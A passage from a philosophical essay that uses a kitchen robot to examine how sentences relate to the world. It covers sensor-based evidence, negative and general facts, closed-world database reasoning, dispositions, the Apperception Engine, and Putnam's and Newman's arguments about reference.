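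He then describes how a person discovers that their shoelace is untied. Sunlight bounces off the lace and enters the eye, where it changes the shape of a molecule in the retina. This sets off nerve signals that lead the person to recognize that the lace is untied, and their beliefs change even if they had expected it to be tied.

The weight pad works in a similar way. The cup's weight bends a strip of metal, which changes the strip's electrical resistance. A converter turns the resulting voltage into the number 310, and the rule combines this with the camera's score to write "yes". If the table had been empty, the pad would have shown zero and the rule would have written "no". The robot's entry depends on the cup, although no part of the robot compares the sentence with the cup.

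Yudkowsky also imagines an AI that is 98% sure it is a clear day and expects its optical sensors to detect blue outside. But someone has shipped its computer to another continent, where it is night. The sensors detect black, and the AI changes its belief. The AI also represents that writing a different belief into its memory would not change the sky.

This is a good answer to the premise that finding out the truth requires a comparison. It doesn't make the robot infallible, because a sugar jar can start the same chain of causes. How good the link is depends on what would happen in other circumstances. The entry is a good guide if the table would always be empty without the cup. If the owner always puts the sugar jar where the cup was, the entry will stay at "yes" whether the cup is there or not.

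### Austin's conventions

The causal chain explains why the robot writes "yes", but not why "yes" is the right entry for a table with a cup on it. In 1950, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin proposed an answer to a similar question about language. On his account, two kinds of convention connect words to the world. Demonstrative conventions link a statement to a particular situation, and descriptive conventions link the sentence used to make it to a type of situation. The statement is true if the particular situation is of that type.

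This is much like a look-up with two keys. The time and place in the robot's entry would select this table at eight o'clock, and the meaning of On(cup, table) would select the type of situation in which the cup is on the table. The entry is true if the situation at eight o'clock is of that type. The sentence doesn't have to resemble the situation, so nobody has to check a likeness. But Austin's types contain situations, not sensor readings, so a table with only the sugar jar on it is of the wrong type even if its readings pass the engineer's rule.

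Austin applied his conventions to whole statements because he thought matching the parts of a sentence to parts of a fact would project the structure of language onto the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a language has far too many statements for each to have its own convention. A robot's designer avoids this problem by interpreting the names and predicates separately. With 20 names and 10 two-place predicates, 30 assignments are enough to interpret all 4,000 atomic sentences (20 × 20 × 10), and Tarski's clauses extend the interpretation to longer ones.

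P. F. Strawson argued against Austin's account at the same symposium, saying that facts are not things in the world to which a statement could correspond. The cup and the table are in the world, but the fact that the cup is on the table is just what somebody states when they truly say that it is. Strawson also thought Austin had explained when one may correctly use a sentence, but had missed what people do when they call a statement true, which is usually to agree with it or confirm it. Austin later replied that people do call events and the conditions of things facts, and that these are in the world.

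Strawson's criticism is a problem for theories that need facts as separate objects. It matters less for the robot, because its T-sentence mentions only a cup, a table and one being on the other. If Strawson is right, a sceptic shouldn't state the comparison argument as one about comparing a belief with a fact. But the sceptic could talk about comparing the belief with the cup instead, and the reply about causes would also apply to that version.

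### Errors that a machine can find by itself

Mark Bickhard, an American psychologist and philosopher, has developed a version of the comparison argument for machines since the 1980s. An encoding, in his sense, stands for something by way of another representation. In Morse code, three dots can stand for the letter S because the operators already know the letter. A machine that had only encodings of its inputs would have no such prior knowledge to give them meaning.

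According to Bickhard, such a machine also couldn't detect its own errors. Suppose the camera puts the robot into the state "cup" when it is pointed at the sugar jar. To find out whether this state is correct, the robot would have to check what is on the table. But if it looks again in the same way, it will get "cup" again. Wittgenstein compared this kind of check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that a report in it is true.

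Bickhard's conclusion is too strong for a robot with several sensors. If the camera reports a cup, the pad reads zero, and the robot has a rule that a cup in this spot weighs at least 250 grams, the robot can tell that something must be wrong, as Neurath's machine could when it rang its bell. Bickhard is right that a robot with a single sensor and no expectations cannot notice a mistake.

His remedy is to give the machine expectations about the results of its actions, much as Sutton proposed to let a machine verify its own knowledge. He holds that a robot represents a cup partly by anticipating what will happen if it reaches for the handle. If it reaches and the contact sensor stays at 0, the robot can detect the failure by itself.

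A defender of the comparison argument will point out that the 0 is yet another input, and that the sensor's wire could be loose. But the 0 can still be informative. Suppose 5% of the robot's "cup" entries are really jars. The robot never makes contact with a handle on a jar, and it also fails to on 2% of real cups. After one failed attempt, the probability that the object is a jar rises from 5% to

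0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72%.

If failures on real cups are independent, a second failed attempt raises the probability from 72% to about 99%. If they all come from a loose wire that stays loose, the probability remains at 72% after a second failure. The robot would then have to check the wire, perhaps by touching something it has other reasons to think is solid.

The robot needs figures like the 2% before it can do this calculation, and those figures might be wrong too. It also needs one of its expectations to fail. For example, the frozen sensors near Perpignan gave no wrong value until the aircraft's angle changed.

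### The weakest premise for a machine

For a machine, the premise that facts are available only through other beliefs is mostly right if "belief" includes any stored sentence. A designer might object that the pad's reading is a physical effect of the cup, not a belief. This is true of the voltage, but the reading has no bearing on On(cup, table) until the robot applies a rule to it, and the result is a sentence that can be false. Carnap's dictionary and Sellars's tie have the same feature.

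The premise that we must compare a belief with a fact to find out whether the belief is true is much weaker. The robot needs sensors that respond to the cup, a rule that usually gives the right answer, and enough different expectations that its mistakes tend to show up. Whether it has these depends on how it is built and on the kitchen. The robot can have a true sentence about the cup, and good evidence for that sentence, without first proving that it meets these conditions.

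A sceptic can still ask how the robot knows that its sensors and rules are reliable. It may not know, although it can get evidence by testing them against one another. The engineer can test them from outside, but only with senses that she has never compared directly with the world. Neither can rule out an error that would leave all their observations as they are. So there is reason to doubt that either can be certain about the cup, but the comparison argument was supposed to show that they can't find out anything about it.

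## Sentences that no sensor can report

The weight pad is a good guide to On(cup, table) because the cup presses on it. But an absent cup doesn't press on anything, and a cup that stood on the table yesterday has no effect on what the pad shows now. To judge whether "there is no cup here" or "the cup was here yesterday" is true, the robot needs more than the readings the cup is causing.

### Absent cups and complete lists

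On Russell's version of the correspondence view, a true belief has a corresponding fact. That fact is easy to name for "the cup is on the table" but harder to name for "there is no cup here". Russell concluded that the world contains negative facts as well as positive ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory*, he claimed that he nearly produced a riot when he suggested this at a Harvard seminar. One reason to resist this idea is that an empty table would come with a fact about the missing cup, another about the missing teapot, and so on for everything that isn't there.

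*Negative facts* (Oaklander, 2005) describes several philosophers' attempts to do without negative facts. Raphael Demos, a contemporary of Russell's, appealed to incompatibility. On this view, "the cup is not on the floor" is true because the cup is on the table, which excludes its being on the floor. This works less well for "there is no cup here", which needs a positive fact about the table that excludes every cup. The table's bareness is not such a fact, because "bare" just means that nothing is on it. Russell also thought that an objective fact of incompatibility was not much simpler than a negative fact.

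Oaklander himself suggests, in work with Miracchi, that a positive sentence is false when the fact it needs is absent, and that this absence isn't a further fact. This fits well with Tarski's clause for "not", which makes a negated sentence true whenever the positive sentence isn't true. A robot could then store only positive facts, though it would still need to know that its list was complete.

"Every cup is clean" depends on completeness too. Suppose the kitchen has three cups, all clean. The facts about these three don't guarantee that every cup is clean, because there might have been a fourth, dirty one. Russell therefore accepted general facts as well. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a totality fact, the fact that certain positive facts are all the facts there are. This rules out anything further being the case, so Armstrong no longer needed a separate negative fact for each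 missing thing.

Raimondi, in *Something negative about totality facts*, quotes Russell's remark that people have an "almost unquenchable desire" to avoid admitting negative facts. A totality fact doesn't quite satisfy that desire, because "these are all the facts" means that there are no others. Armstrong accepted one partly negative fact as better than endless negative facts. That seems reasonable, although anyone who finds negative facts unintelligible will not be much happier with one than with many.

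### The closed-world assumption

Database designers face a practical version of this problem. With 20 names, the predicate On has 400 entries, and in most kitchens nearly all of them are "no", so storing them is wasteful. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes two ways to treat what a database leaves out. Under the open-world assumption, the database gives an answer only if it can prove it from what it contains. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple positive sentence counts as false whenever there is no proof of it. People read airline timetables this way. If the timetable lists no flight at noon, they conclude that there isn't one.

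Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, added two assumptions. Domain closure means that no individuals exist besides those in the database. The unique name assumption means that different names stand for different individuals. Domain closure resembles Armstrong's totality fact, but that fact is a feature of the world, whereas Reiter's assumptions are choices about how to read a database. These choices give true answers only if the database is complete.

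Suppose a cup is on the table, hidden from the camera by a cereal box and beyond the edge of the weight pad, which reads zero. The robot has no proof of On(cup, table), so under the closed-world assumption it falsely concludes "not On(cup, table)", even though its sensors are working and its inference follows the rule. If the hidden cup is dirty, domain closure will also lead the robot to store "every cup is clean". The unique name assumption can also fail. If the robot loses sight of cup-22 and calls it cup-23 when it reappears, it will count two cups.

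When the robot moves the box and sees the cup, it has to withdraw its conclusion. New information can overturn a closed-world conclusion, but not the deductive conclusions in Chisholm's argument. Closed-world reasoning can also produce a contradiction. If the robot knows only that the cup is in cupboard 4 or cupboard 5, it can't prove either alternative, so it assumes that the cup is in neither. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a Horn database, which contains no sentences that join positive alternatives with "or". But a robot looking for a lost cup needs to store such sentences.

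A more careful design would apply the assumption only to places the camera can see. Suppose the cup has a 50% chance of being on the table, and the camera detects 98% of the cups in plain view and never reports one that isn't there. If the whole table is visible and the camera detects no cup, the chance that the cup is on the table falls to about 2%. If the box hides a fifth of the table, and a cup on the table is equally likely to be anywhere on it, the chance falls only to about 18%. To use "I see no cup" as evidence for "there is no cup", the robot needs an estimate of how likely it would be to detect a cup if there were one.

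Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* treats the closed-world assumption as one of several kinds of default, a conclusion that a system draws unless it contradicts something the system knows. The paper includes a verse with the lines "If I don't know I don't know / I think I know", which also describes the robot in front of the cereal box.

Another of these defaults is that things stay as they are unless something changes them. If the robot saw the cup on the table two days ago and has no record of anyone moving it, it can infer that "the cup was here yesterday" is true. Otherwise it has to rely on yesterday's log. If the engineer then deletes the log and wipes the table, the robot may have nothing left to measure that depends on whether the cup was there. Someone who defines truth as passing the look-up would have to say that the sentence was true until she deleted the log, but it's hard to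 believe that deleting it changed anything about yesterday.

### Whether the cup would break

"The cup would break if dropped" is about something that hasn't happened and may never happen. Philosophers call properties like fragility dispositions. The robot can observe drops and breakages, but defining the predicate Fragile as "breaks whenever someone drops it" would misclassify some objects that nobody ever drops. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so a steel pan that has always stayed on its shelf would count as fragile.

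Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, discussed this problem for "soluble in water", using a wooden match that burned up without ever touching water. The simple definition would count the match as soluble. Carnap instead proposed a reduction sentence, which puts the test condition first. Brykczyński (1997), in *Predykaty dyspozycyjne i definicje cząstkowe*, gives it as a formula, which means that if anyone puts x into water at time t, then x is soluble in water if and only if x dissolves at t. For the cup, the reduction sentence is that if someone drops x at t, then x is fragile if and only if x breaks at t.

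| History of the object | Simple definition | Reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dropped it and it broke | fragile | fragile |
| Someone dropped it and it stayed whole | not fragile | not fragile |
| Nobody ever dropped it | fragile | undecided |

The reduction sentence avoids the wrong answer about the pan by giving no answer. Carnap allowed adding more reduction sentences to cover more cases. For example, one might specify that if someone taps an object with a spoon, it is fragile if and only if it rings. But the two sentences together imply that anything that undergoes both tests rings if and only if it breaks. This claim about the world could be false, so the pair can't be just a stipulation about what "fragile" means.

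Even the first sentence needs correction. Suppose the robot drops cup-22 onto a thick rug and it stays whole, then later drops it onto tiles and it breaks. The reduction sentence then implies that the cup is both fragile and not fragile. The engineer would have to specify the floor, the height of the fall, and perhaps how the cup lands.

This was a retreat from Carnap's earlier hope of translating every scientific statement into one about experience. By 1936 he denied that such a translation would always preserve truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. A reduction sentence connects "fragile" to observation without supplying a phrase that could replace it everywhere. The connection can also be very loose. Lutz (2014) argues in *Carnap on empirical significance* that requiring a term to be introducible through chains of reduction sentences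 is an almost trivial test of its empirical significance.

An undecided case becomes risky if the robot also makes the closed-world assumption. It can't prove that an undropped cup is fragile, so it will conclude that the cup isn't fragile and may put a heavy pan on top of it. *Dispositional Properties* (1967) distinguishes "not soluble" from "insoluble", and the robot similarly needs to distinguish a cup it can't show to be fragile from one that would survive a fall.

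The engineer knows that cup-22 is porcelain and that porcelain cups usually break on tiles, so she doesn't have to drop it to find out whether it would break. She relies on the cup's material, a feature it has all the time but that the robot's camera and pad don't measure.

### Objects behind the readings

"The cup is made of atoms" is even further from sensor outputs, because no sensor in the kitchen responds to a single atom. Chemists accepted atoms largely because they explained other observations, such as the fixed proportions in which elements combine. In *Challenges to Machine Learning*, McCarthy criticised learning programs for aiming at appearances, even though our senses directly reveal only part of a complicated world.

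His puzzle "Appearance and Reality" turns this complaint into a small task in which the solver sees a two-dimensional display and has to infer the three-dimensional objects behind it. A simplified version could use a row of six squares in the robot's camera image. Blue always fills squares 3 and 4. A red patch appears in square 1, then in square 2, is missing for two frames, and then appears in squares 5 and 6. Someone who describes only the patches has to say that one red patch vanished and another appeared two frames later, where the first would have been if it had kept moving. Someone who adds depth can say that one red cup moves a square per frame and passes behind a blue box. This theory also implies that if somebody had lifted the box in the fourth frame, the cup would have been visible in square 4.

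Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, credit McCarthy with the idea that some readings make sense only if one assumes hidden objects. They built a program, the Apperception Engine, that looks for such objects. It works as follows:

1. The engine receives a sequence of readings that another system has already turned into simple sentences, such as "sensor a is on". Some readings may be missing. It also receives basic constraints, such as that each sensor is either on or off and never both.
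2. It chooses a template, which fixes the kinds of objects and predicates a theory may use and limits the number and length of its rules.
3. Within the template, a logic solver looks for a theory. A theory has starting facts, rules about what holds at the same time, rules about what happens next, and constraints.
4. Running the theory forward produces a complete history. Facts persist from one step to the next unless something incompatible replaces them.
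5. The solver accepts the theory only if this history contains every reading and meets four conditions of unity. A chain of relations must link every pair of objects. Every predicate must belong to a constraint. The facts at each step must satisfy all the constraints, and the rules must connect each step to the next.
6. The engine keeps the theory with the lowest cost, counted as the number of starting facts plus the number of simple formulas in the rules. Then it tries larger templates until time runs out.

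The engine's constraints work rather like Demos's incompatibilities. The engine represents that a sensor isn't on by using the positive fact that it is off. Evans and colleagues chose this over treating whatever the program can't derive as false, mainly because it keeps the logic simpler and the calculations fast. Without the constraint in step 1, the engine could "explain" any readings by supposing that the sensor is always both on and off.

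Their main example has two sensors, a and b, and ten steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Reading of b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |
| Inferred state of c | off | on | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | off |

The last row belongs to an unseen object, c. In this theory, the three objects form a ring, and at each step b takes the previous state of a, c takes that of b, and a takes that of c. This accounts for every reading and fills the gaps. For example, a must have been off at step 5, and both sensors will be on at step 10. The theory has six starting facts and two rules with three formulas each, for a total size of 12. A rival theory without a hidden object gives each sensor three internal states and has a size of 16. Another, in which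 the sensors move across three hidden cells, has a size of 17. All three fit the readings, so the engine selects the smallest, which is the theory with c.

### How well the engine did

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) tested the engine in five domains, with a limit of four hours per task on an ordinary desktop computer. A task counted as correct only if the engine got every withheld value right.

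| Domain | Tasks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rings of 11 cells that switch on and off by fixed rules | 256 | 97.3% |
| Drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73.3% |
| Letter sequences from intelligence tests | 30 | 76.7% |
| Combining light and touch sensors | 20 | 85% |
| Objects that pass behind one another | 20 | 90% |

In the first domain, the engine's input didn't include which cells were neighbours, so it had to infer this from the readings. In the third, one puzzle was to continue the sequence b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e, b. The engine explained this with three hidden objects that a sensor visits in turn. Two always show b, and the third moves one letter along the alphabet after each visit.

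Evans and colleagues call the result on letter sequences human-level, but they cite an earlier study of 25 students on 12 such puzzles for the human results. Two small neural networks did far worse than the engine, getting at most 18.7% correct in any of the first three domains. Each network could train only on the one short sequence it had to complete, which Evans and colleagues acknowledge is unusually little data for a neural network. The comparison therefore shows more about how much the engine gains from its built-in assumptions than about what neural networks can learn.

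Two of the domains closely resemble the kitchen. In the sensor-combining tasks, light sensors and touch sensors observed the same ring of cells. The engine couldn't relate the sensors to each other directly, so it had to assume cells that both kinds observe to satisfy the condition that a chain of relations links everything. Similarly, the robot could connect a camera image and a reading of 310 grams by assuming a cup that causes both.

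In the hidden-object tasks, several objects moved along the rows of a grid, and an "eye" below each column detected only the nearest object in it. The engine had to infer where the others were, and it did so in 18 of 20 tasks. This is much better than assuming that an unseen object isn't there. But the readings identified each object whenever it was visible, so the engine never had to infer whether an object that reappeared was the same one that had disappeared.

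The conditions of unity contributed unequally to accuracy on the rings. Removing the requirement that every predicate belong to a constraint lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 5.3%, because old facts then never went away. Removing the requirement that relations link all objects lowered it only to 95.7%, or four fewer tasks out of 256.

A theory can also meet every condition and still be false. In the seven ring tasks that the engine failed, it found a unified theory that fitted all the readings it had received but made a wrong prediction. Evans and colleagues also proved that every sequence of readings consistent with the initial constraints has some unified theory, so the existence of one is no evidence that it is true. In the example with sensors a and b, nobody can check whether c exists, because the readings are invented. In the grid tasks, the positions of the hidden objects determined whether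 the engine's answers were true, and the experimenters knew those positions.

The engine was also less accurate at inferring the first step of a ring from later ones. With the starting arrangement in these tests, more than half of the 256 sets of rules immediately erase all information about the first step. Under one of them, every cell switches off and stays off, so many different first steps lead to the same later steps. Each run still had one particular first step, just as the cup either was or wasn't on the table yesterday.

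The engine is limited to fairly small problems, and its basic version assumes error-free readings and deterministic rules. If the system that supplies its sentences mislabels a sugar jar as a cup, the engine will try to explain the presence of a cup. Evans and colleagues describe an extension for noisy readings, but occasional noise is a different problem from consistently mislabeling a jar as a cup.

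### Seven cups

The robot could try to test "7 is prime" by arranging seven cups in equal rows. With two rows, one cup is left over. If the camera reported two equal rows, the engineer would conclude that it had missed a cup or counted one twice. She wouldn't conclude that 7 is even, because the number 7 doesn't cause readings and no reading could count against its being prime.

A short proof shows that 7 is prime. If 7 were the product of two smaller whole numbers, one of them would be at least 2 and no larger than the square root of 7, which is about 2.6. That number would have to be 2, but dividing 7 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. A computer can carry out this check, much as Weyhrauch's program ran a procedure for addition. The check is still a look-up of sorts, but it uses a calculation instead of sensor readings.

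Calculation alone can't establish that there are infinitely many primes, because nobody can check them all. Euclid's proof works for any finite list of primes. If you multiply the primes on the list and add 1, dividing the result by any of them leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. For the primes up to 13, the result is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with a definite list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true sentences about numbers unprovable. So although proof is an exceptionally good test of mathematical truth, truth can't be defined as provability in such a system.

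Some philosophers conclude that there are several kinds of truth. Michael Lynch holds that different properties can play the role of truth for different subjects. A sentence about a cup might be true because it corresponds to how things are, while a sentence in another area might be true because it fits into a body of well-supported claims. This would explain why the robot needs a camera for one sentence and a proof for another.

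In 1997, the philosopher Christine Tappolet raised an objection about arguments that combine subjects. Suppose there are exactly seven cups on the table, and 7 is prime. Then the robot can't arrange them in several equal rows with more than one cup in each. The first premise comes from the camera and the second from arithmetic. A valid argument passes truth from its premises to its conclusion, so it's natural to think that all three sentences are true in the same sense. Lynch can answer that they share the general role of truth, but he then accepts one notion that covers them all.

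One notion of truth seems to be enough. "7 is prime" is true if and only if 7 is prime, and "there is no cup here" is true if and only if there is no cup here. These T-sentences follow the same pattern as the one for On(cup, table), although the robot needs very different procedures to check their right-hand sides. They don't settle what numbers are or whether the world contains negative facts. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1973 that treating mathematical truth like other truth makes it hard to explain how we know about numbers, which don't affect our senses. That difficulty remains. It concerns how proof gives us knowledge of numbers, and a second notion of truth would not by itself remove it.

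## Different mappings that fit the same readings

Three theories fitted the readings in the Apperception Engine's main example, and the engine chose the smallest. Suppose the kitchen robot has also chosen a theory, and it agrees with every reading. Someone could still change what the theory's words refer to while keeping all its sentences and their truth values, and the theory would fit the readings exactly as well as before.

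### Swapping the referents

Hilary Putnam, whose attack on the "God's eye view" McCarthy had answered, used this possibility against realism. The model with a cup, a table and a plate is large enough to show how it works. Move each name to a different object, then adjust the predicates to match:

| Symbol | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| cup | the cup | the table |
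| table | the table | the plate |
| plate | the plate | the cup |
| Dish | the cup, the plate | the table, the cup |
| On | (cup, table), (plate, table) | (table, plate), (cup, plate) |

Under the swapped interpretation, On(cup, table) is about the table and the plate, in that order, and it is true because this pair is in the new set for On. On(table, cup) is about the plate and the table, and it is false, as before. "Every dish is on the table" is still true, because the table and the cup now count as dishes and both have the new relation to the plate.

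The recipe works for any model. A pair goes into the new set exactly when the pair it came from was in the old one, so every atomic sentence keeps its truth value. Tarski's clauses determine the truth of longer sentences from the atomic ones and the list of objects, so the longer sentences keep their truth values too. With three objects there are six such interpretations, including the ordinary one, and with ten there are 3,628,800.

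The swapped interpretation can still fit the readings after somebody moves the cup, because the new relation can follow the old one. In this interpretation, the table replaces the cup and the plate replaces the table, so the table has the new relation to the plate exactly when the cup is on the table. If somebody carries the cup to the sink, On(cup, table) becomes false under both interpretations, although the table and the plate haven't moved. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* mentions an example in which "cat" applies to cherries.

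Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, applied the same idea to a whole theory of the world. Imagine an ideal theory that is consistent, simple, and right about every observation. A realist thinks it could still be false. Putnam argued as follows:

1. Every consistent theory of this kind has a model, by a theorem of Gödel's.
2. If the theory and the world both contain infinitely many things, the theory has a model with exactly as many things as the world.
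3. Pair each thing in that model with a thing in the world, and carry the predicates across.
4. Under the resulting interpretation, the theory is true of the world.

Suppose the sugar jar passes every test anyone will ever carry out. The realist says that On(cup, table) is false, but some interpretation makes the robot's whole theory true, and neither the theory nor the readings rule it out. Putnam concluded that the realist's claim makes no sense unless something singles out a different interpretation as the intended one.

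In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) let observation constrain the interpretation of words as much as possible. He kept all observable things in place and interpreted words like "red" and "touches" correctly for them. This still left "electron" open to reinterpretation, as well as "touches" when it applies to things too small to see. If we fix only the predictions about sensations, even "cat" and "dog" can change their referents. The robot is closer to this second case, because its log contains weights and image scores, not cups. Putnam also asked how a computer program's predicates could come to apply to sets of things outside the machine, since the program operates only on what is inside it.

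### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had made a similar argument half a century earlier. Russell had proposed in 1927 that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Two systems have the same structure if one can pair their members so that a relation holds in one exactly where a matching relation holds in the other. Newman's example was a map of a group of people, with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, though dots are nothing like people.

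Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that Russell had left us with almost no knowledge. Suppose all the robot knows about four unseen things is that some relation connects one of them to each of the other three and connects no other pair. Any four objects fit this description, such as a fridge, a spoon, a clock and a mop. Logicians count any list of pairs as a relation, and the list fridge–spoon, fridge–clock, fridge–mop has the right structure. So the robot has learned only that there are four things.

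Russell could have objected that such a list isn't a real relation, so Newman named the objects a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" then connects a to each of the others and no other pair. This relation is trivial, but it's more than a list. If Russell had asked for an important relation instead, he would have needed a way to tell which relations are important while knowing only which things they connect. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as which events are next to each other in space, time and the order of causes. Russell accepted Newman's objection in a letter.

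The force of Newman's objection depends on what Russell meant. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of his view. On the first, we know only that some relations or other make the theory true, which tells us little more than how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the actual relations between things, which is a great deal to know even if we can't identify the things. For example, "some relation connects two of these objects to the third" is almost trivially true, while "two of these objects are resting on the third" could easily be false. But the robot can claim to know that two objects are resting on the third only if On already stands for resting on something, and Putnam's swap calls that into question.

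### "Just more theory"

On a causal account of reference, "cup" refers to the cup because the cup causes the robot's readings. Adding this account to the theory doesn't rule out the swapped interpretation, because the account is just more theory and can be reinterpreted by the same swap. Putnam replied to the causal account that it's as hard to explain how "causes" refers to one particular relation as how "cat" refers to cats. In the robot's case, we can add the pad's eight o'clock reading to the model as a fourth object and add the sentence Causes(cup, reading) to the theory. If we then swap the other three objects as before, the new set for Causes contains the pair (table, reading), so the sentence is still true, with "cup" standing for the table.

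David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought this answer confused two demands. The causal account requires the thing that "cup" refers to actually to cause the reading, not just that the sentence "the cup causes the reading" be true under some interpretation. The table didn't cause the pad to show 310 grams, so the swapped interpretation fails, whatever the robot's sentences about causes could mean.

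Lewis admitted that Putnam's side can't lose the debate, because a sceptic can respond to any proposed constraint on reference by asking what the words used to state it refer to. But he thought the constraint could still be correct, and that those words could refer to the right things because of it. He compared Putnam's view to a joke about a philosopher who rejects every counterexample to his theory by saying he intended his words to have no counterexamples.

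Lewis also noticed that the argument never uses the assumption that the theory is ideal. Even a theory on which there is a dragon in the kitchen would be true under some interpretation, if it is consistent and the world contains enough things. A consistent theory could be wrong only about how many things there are, which is very close to Newman's result. He found this incredible and took it as proof that something else must constrain reference.

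His own candidate was naturalness. Sets whose boundaries follow real similarities in nature make better referents. Silver things are a more natural set than metal things, green things are worse, and grue things are worse still. ("Grue" is an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.) The correct interpretation is the one that best combines natural referents with making the theory true. Physicists discover the most natural properties, and other properties rank lower the longer their definitions in terms of those are. The relation that the table has to the plate whenever the cup is on the table would need a longer definition than On, so it is a worse referent.

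Putnam called these natural classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and he could also treat "natural" as one more word to reinterpret. Lewis gave the same reply as for causes, that the referents have to be natural, whatever the word "natural" refers to. Someone who accepts this reply may still wonder how anyone could check which classes are natural. The causal constraint has the advantage that an engineer can test it.

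### What a sensor can settle

When the engineer lifts the cup, the pad's reading falls from 310 grams to zero. The reading doesn't change when she moves the plate, which is beyond the pad, or scratches the table. Putnam could reinterpret her report of these tests, but the pad would still respond to the cup and not the table. A physical sensor is a causal connection, not a sentence about one, so it seems to escape the "just more theory" answer, though it doesn't give the robot an argument that would convince Putnam.

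The causal connection fixes the reference of some predicates better than others. It largely fixes "weighs more than 250 grams" for objects on the pad, because the reading depends on little besides weight, and it largely fixes "red" in steady light. It is less adequate for "cup". The image-recognition program responds to both cups and printed jars, and the causal connection alone doesn't determine whether a "yes" for a jar is a mistake. Theories of what fixes the content of such a state try to answer that question. For the predicate On, the pad covers only one part of one table, and applying the predicate to other tables relies on the engineer's generalisation. Words like "fragile" and "atom" aren't directly connected to the robot's sensors, so they have to get their reference from other words and perhaps from something like Lewis's naturalness.

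Even a good causal connection can leave several candidates for what a symbol refers to. In 1960, the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The natural translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" and "momentary stage of a rabbit" also fit, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached parts and stages of one. Likewise, the robot's camera readings fit both "cup" and "undetached cup part".

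Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, proposes treating the meaning of "gavagai" as an empirical question about a symbol G in the speaker's brain, which becomes active when the speaker says the word. If a rabbit was present on 95 of the 100 occasions when G was active, and a storm followed on 20, then G is a much better sign of rabbits than of storms. More observations could rule out storms altogether, but not undetached rabbit parts. Armstrong accepts that G is a symbol for both rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, and he counts the two as synonymous if nothing in the speaker's usual surroundings could distinguish them.

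Quine argued that counting cannot separate them, even though one rabbit has many parts, because a translator could also reinterpret "the same" so that it connects any two parts of one rabbit. Armstrong suggests looking inside the speaker instead. If the brain has one symbol for "part of an animal" and another for "undetached", we can check whether they become active together with G. This would be easier with a robot, because its engineer can read its memory, but she would first have to establish which of its variables stands for "part".

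Lewis considered undetached rabbit parts at most slightly less natural than rabbits, so he expected some uncertainty of this kind to remain. The uncertainty makes little difference in the kitchen, because anyone who hands the engineer an undetached part of a cup also hands her the cup.

### When one program contains another

Computer programs raise a similar problem. In *When Does One Program Embed Another?* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski asks when a large program contains a running copy of a smaller one, if nothing marks where the copy is. He hoped the answer would help make the correspondence theory of truth precise.

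His first proposal compares the histories of two programs, A and B, where a history records every bit in a program's memory at every step. B embeds A if a computable rule takes each place in A's history to a place in B's history with the same bit. This is far too easy to satisfy, because B's history only needs to contain one 0 and one 1. The rule can run A itself and point to whichever of the two matches A's bit. If A's history begins 1, 0, 1, 1, the rule points to B's 1, then its 0, then its 1 twice more. The rule supplies all the structure of A's history, much as the list of pairs did in Newman's objection.

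Demski proposes testing a mapping by flipping a bit in A and the matching bit in B. Everything that follows should still match if the mapping is right. If A computes its second bit as the opposite of its first, changing the first from 1 to 0 changes the second from 0 to 1. In B, flipping the chosen 1 doesn't change the chosen 0 unless the program connects them, so the false match fails the test.

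The rule still misclassifies some cases. A program that works through every formula made from "and", "or" and "not", reusing earlier results, would count as embedding every other program. A genuine copy of A that stops when it detects tampering would not count. When Demski allowed patterns of bits to match other patterns, a simulated world without any computer could count as embedding A, because the rule could match each intervention on A with an altered version of the world that already contained a suitable computer.

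In a companion essay from the same year, he sketched what this would mean for beliefs. A model is meaningful if there is exactly one way to pair its variables with real-world variables that preserves which depend on which and pairs each observed variable with itself. The last condition treats sensors specially, because the symbol for the pad's reading has to stand for that reading. Demski thought this version too strict, because "table" stands for a cluster of many physical variables, not a single one. He was also unsure whether reality has a unique description to compare the model with.

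### Two hidden variables and a rotation

Statisticians have a precise version of the question for hidden variables. Let T be the level of tea in the cup and L the brightness of the lamp. Both vary independently with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, in units that give each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two sensors each report a different weighted sum of T and L, and the robot has to work out the hidden variables without knowing the weights. Now define two other variables:

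P = (T + L)/√2 and Q = (L − T)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. P and Q each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because these variables are Gaussian, zero covariance means that P and Q are independent, just like T and L. A sensor that reports 2T + L also reports (3P − Q)/√2. Both descriptions therefore give the same distribution of readings, and more readings wouldn't help the robot choose between them. If it settles on P and Q, it will predict its readings as well as it would with T and L, even though P and Q each mix tea and light.

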